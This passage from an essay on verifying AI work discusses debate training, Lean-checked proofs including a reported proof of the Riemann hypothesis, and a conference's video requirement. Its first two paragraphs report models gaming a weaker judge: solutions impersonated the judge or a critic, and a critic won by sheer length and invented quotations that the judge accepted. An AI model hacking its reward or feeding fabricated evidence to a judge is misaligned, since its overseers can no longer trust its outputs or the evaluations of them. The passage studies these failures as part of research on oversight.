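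Debate may be more useful in training, where the pressure on premise 4 arises. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, its approval rose while the solutions became less accurate. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, and it received more reward as a critic when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones then held roughly steady for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 without it, and 77.3 when a program checked answers against a key.

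The critic learned to exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. A limit of up to 150 words kept training stable, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a critic may need more room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them as real. Debate training also took longer, because half of each batch was used to train the critic and the model had to learn in smaller steps. Nobody yet knows whether the benefit extends to tasks without definite answers, such as forecasts.

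### Proofs that nobody has to read

In some areas of mathematics, a grader can now confirm that a result is correct without a readable explanation. Lean is a language in which a proof spells out every inference, and a small program rejects the proof unless each one follows from the axioms and earlier results. Sun notes that Lean gives an absolute guarantee, but its use depends on large libraries of definitions and theorems that people have to build and maintain.

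On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with the company's model, Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) reported that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and that the communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. Reading the proof at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed the result by computer, along with a 76,000-line version posted on November 25, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

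This kind of check does not depend on any of the four premises. How plausible a proof looks does not affect the result, and training a model to please human readers would not help a false proof pass. People still have to read the theorem as stated in Lean and the definitions behind it, a tiny fraction of the whole, to make sure it is the theorem they care about, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of something else. The method does not work for the other three tasks. A logic solver can confirm that 2025 − 1992 is 33, but the year of Hubble's launch, the contents of a scan and the chance that a borrower will repay cannot be derived from axioms.

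A computer-checked proof can show people that a theorem is true without helping them understand why. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, describes a similar problem in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). It writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission to the 2027 conference therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

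The video is evidence about the author, and its quality does not affect whether a theorem is true or its proof has a gap. The theorem still has to be judged by its proof, which reviewers can examine and Lean can check if it is written in Lean. As a test of understanding, the video relies on premise 1 as it applies to people, for whom the link between explaining and doing is moderate. An author could also rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, but unexpected questions would be harder to prepare for in that way.
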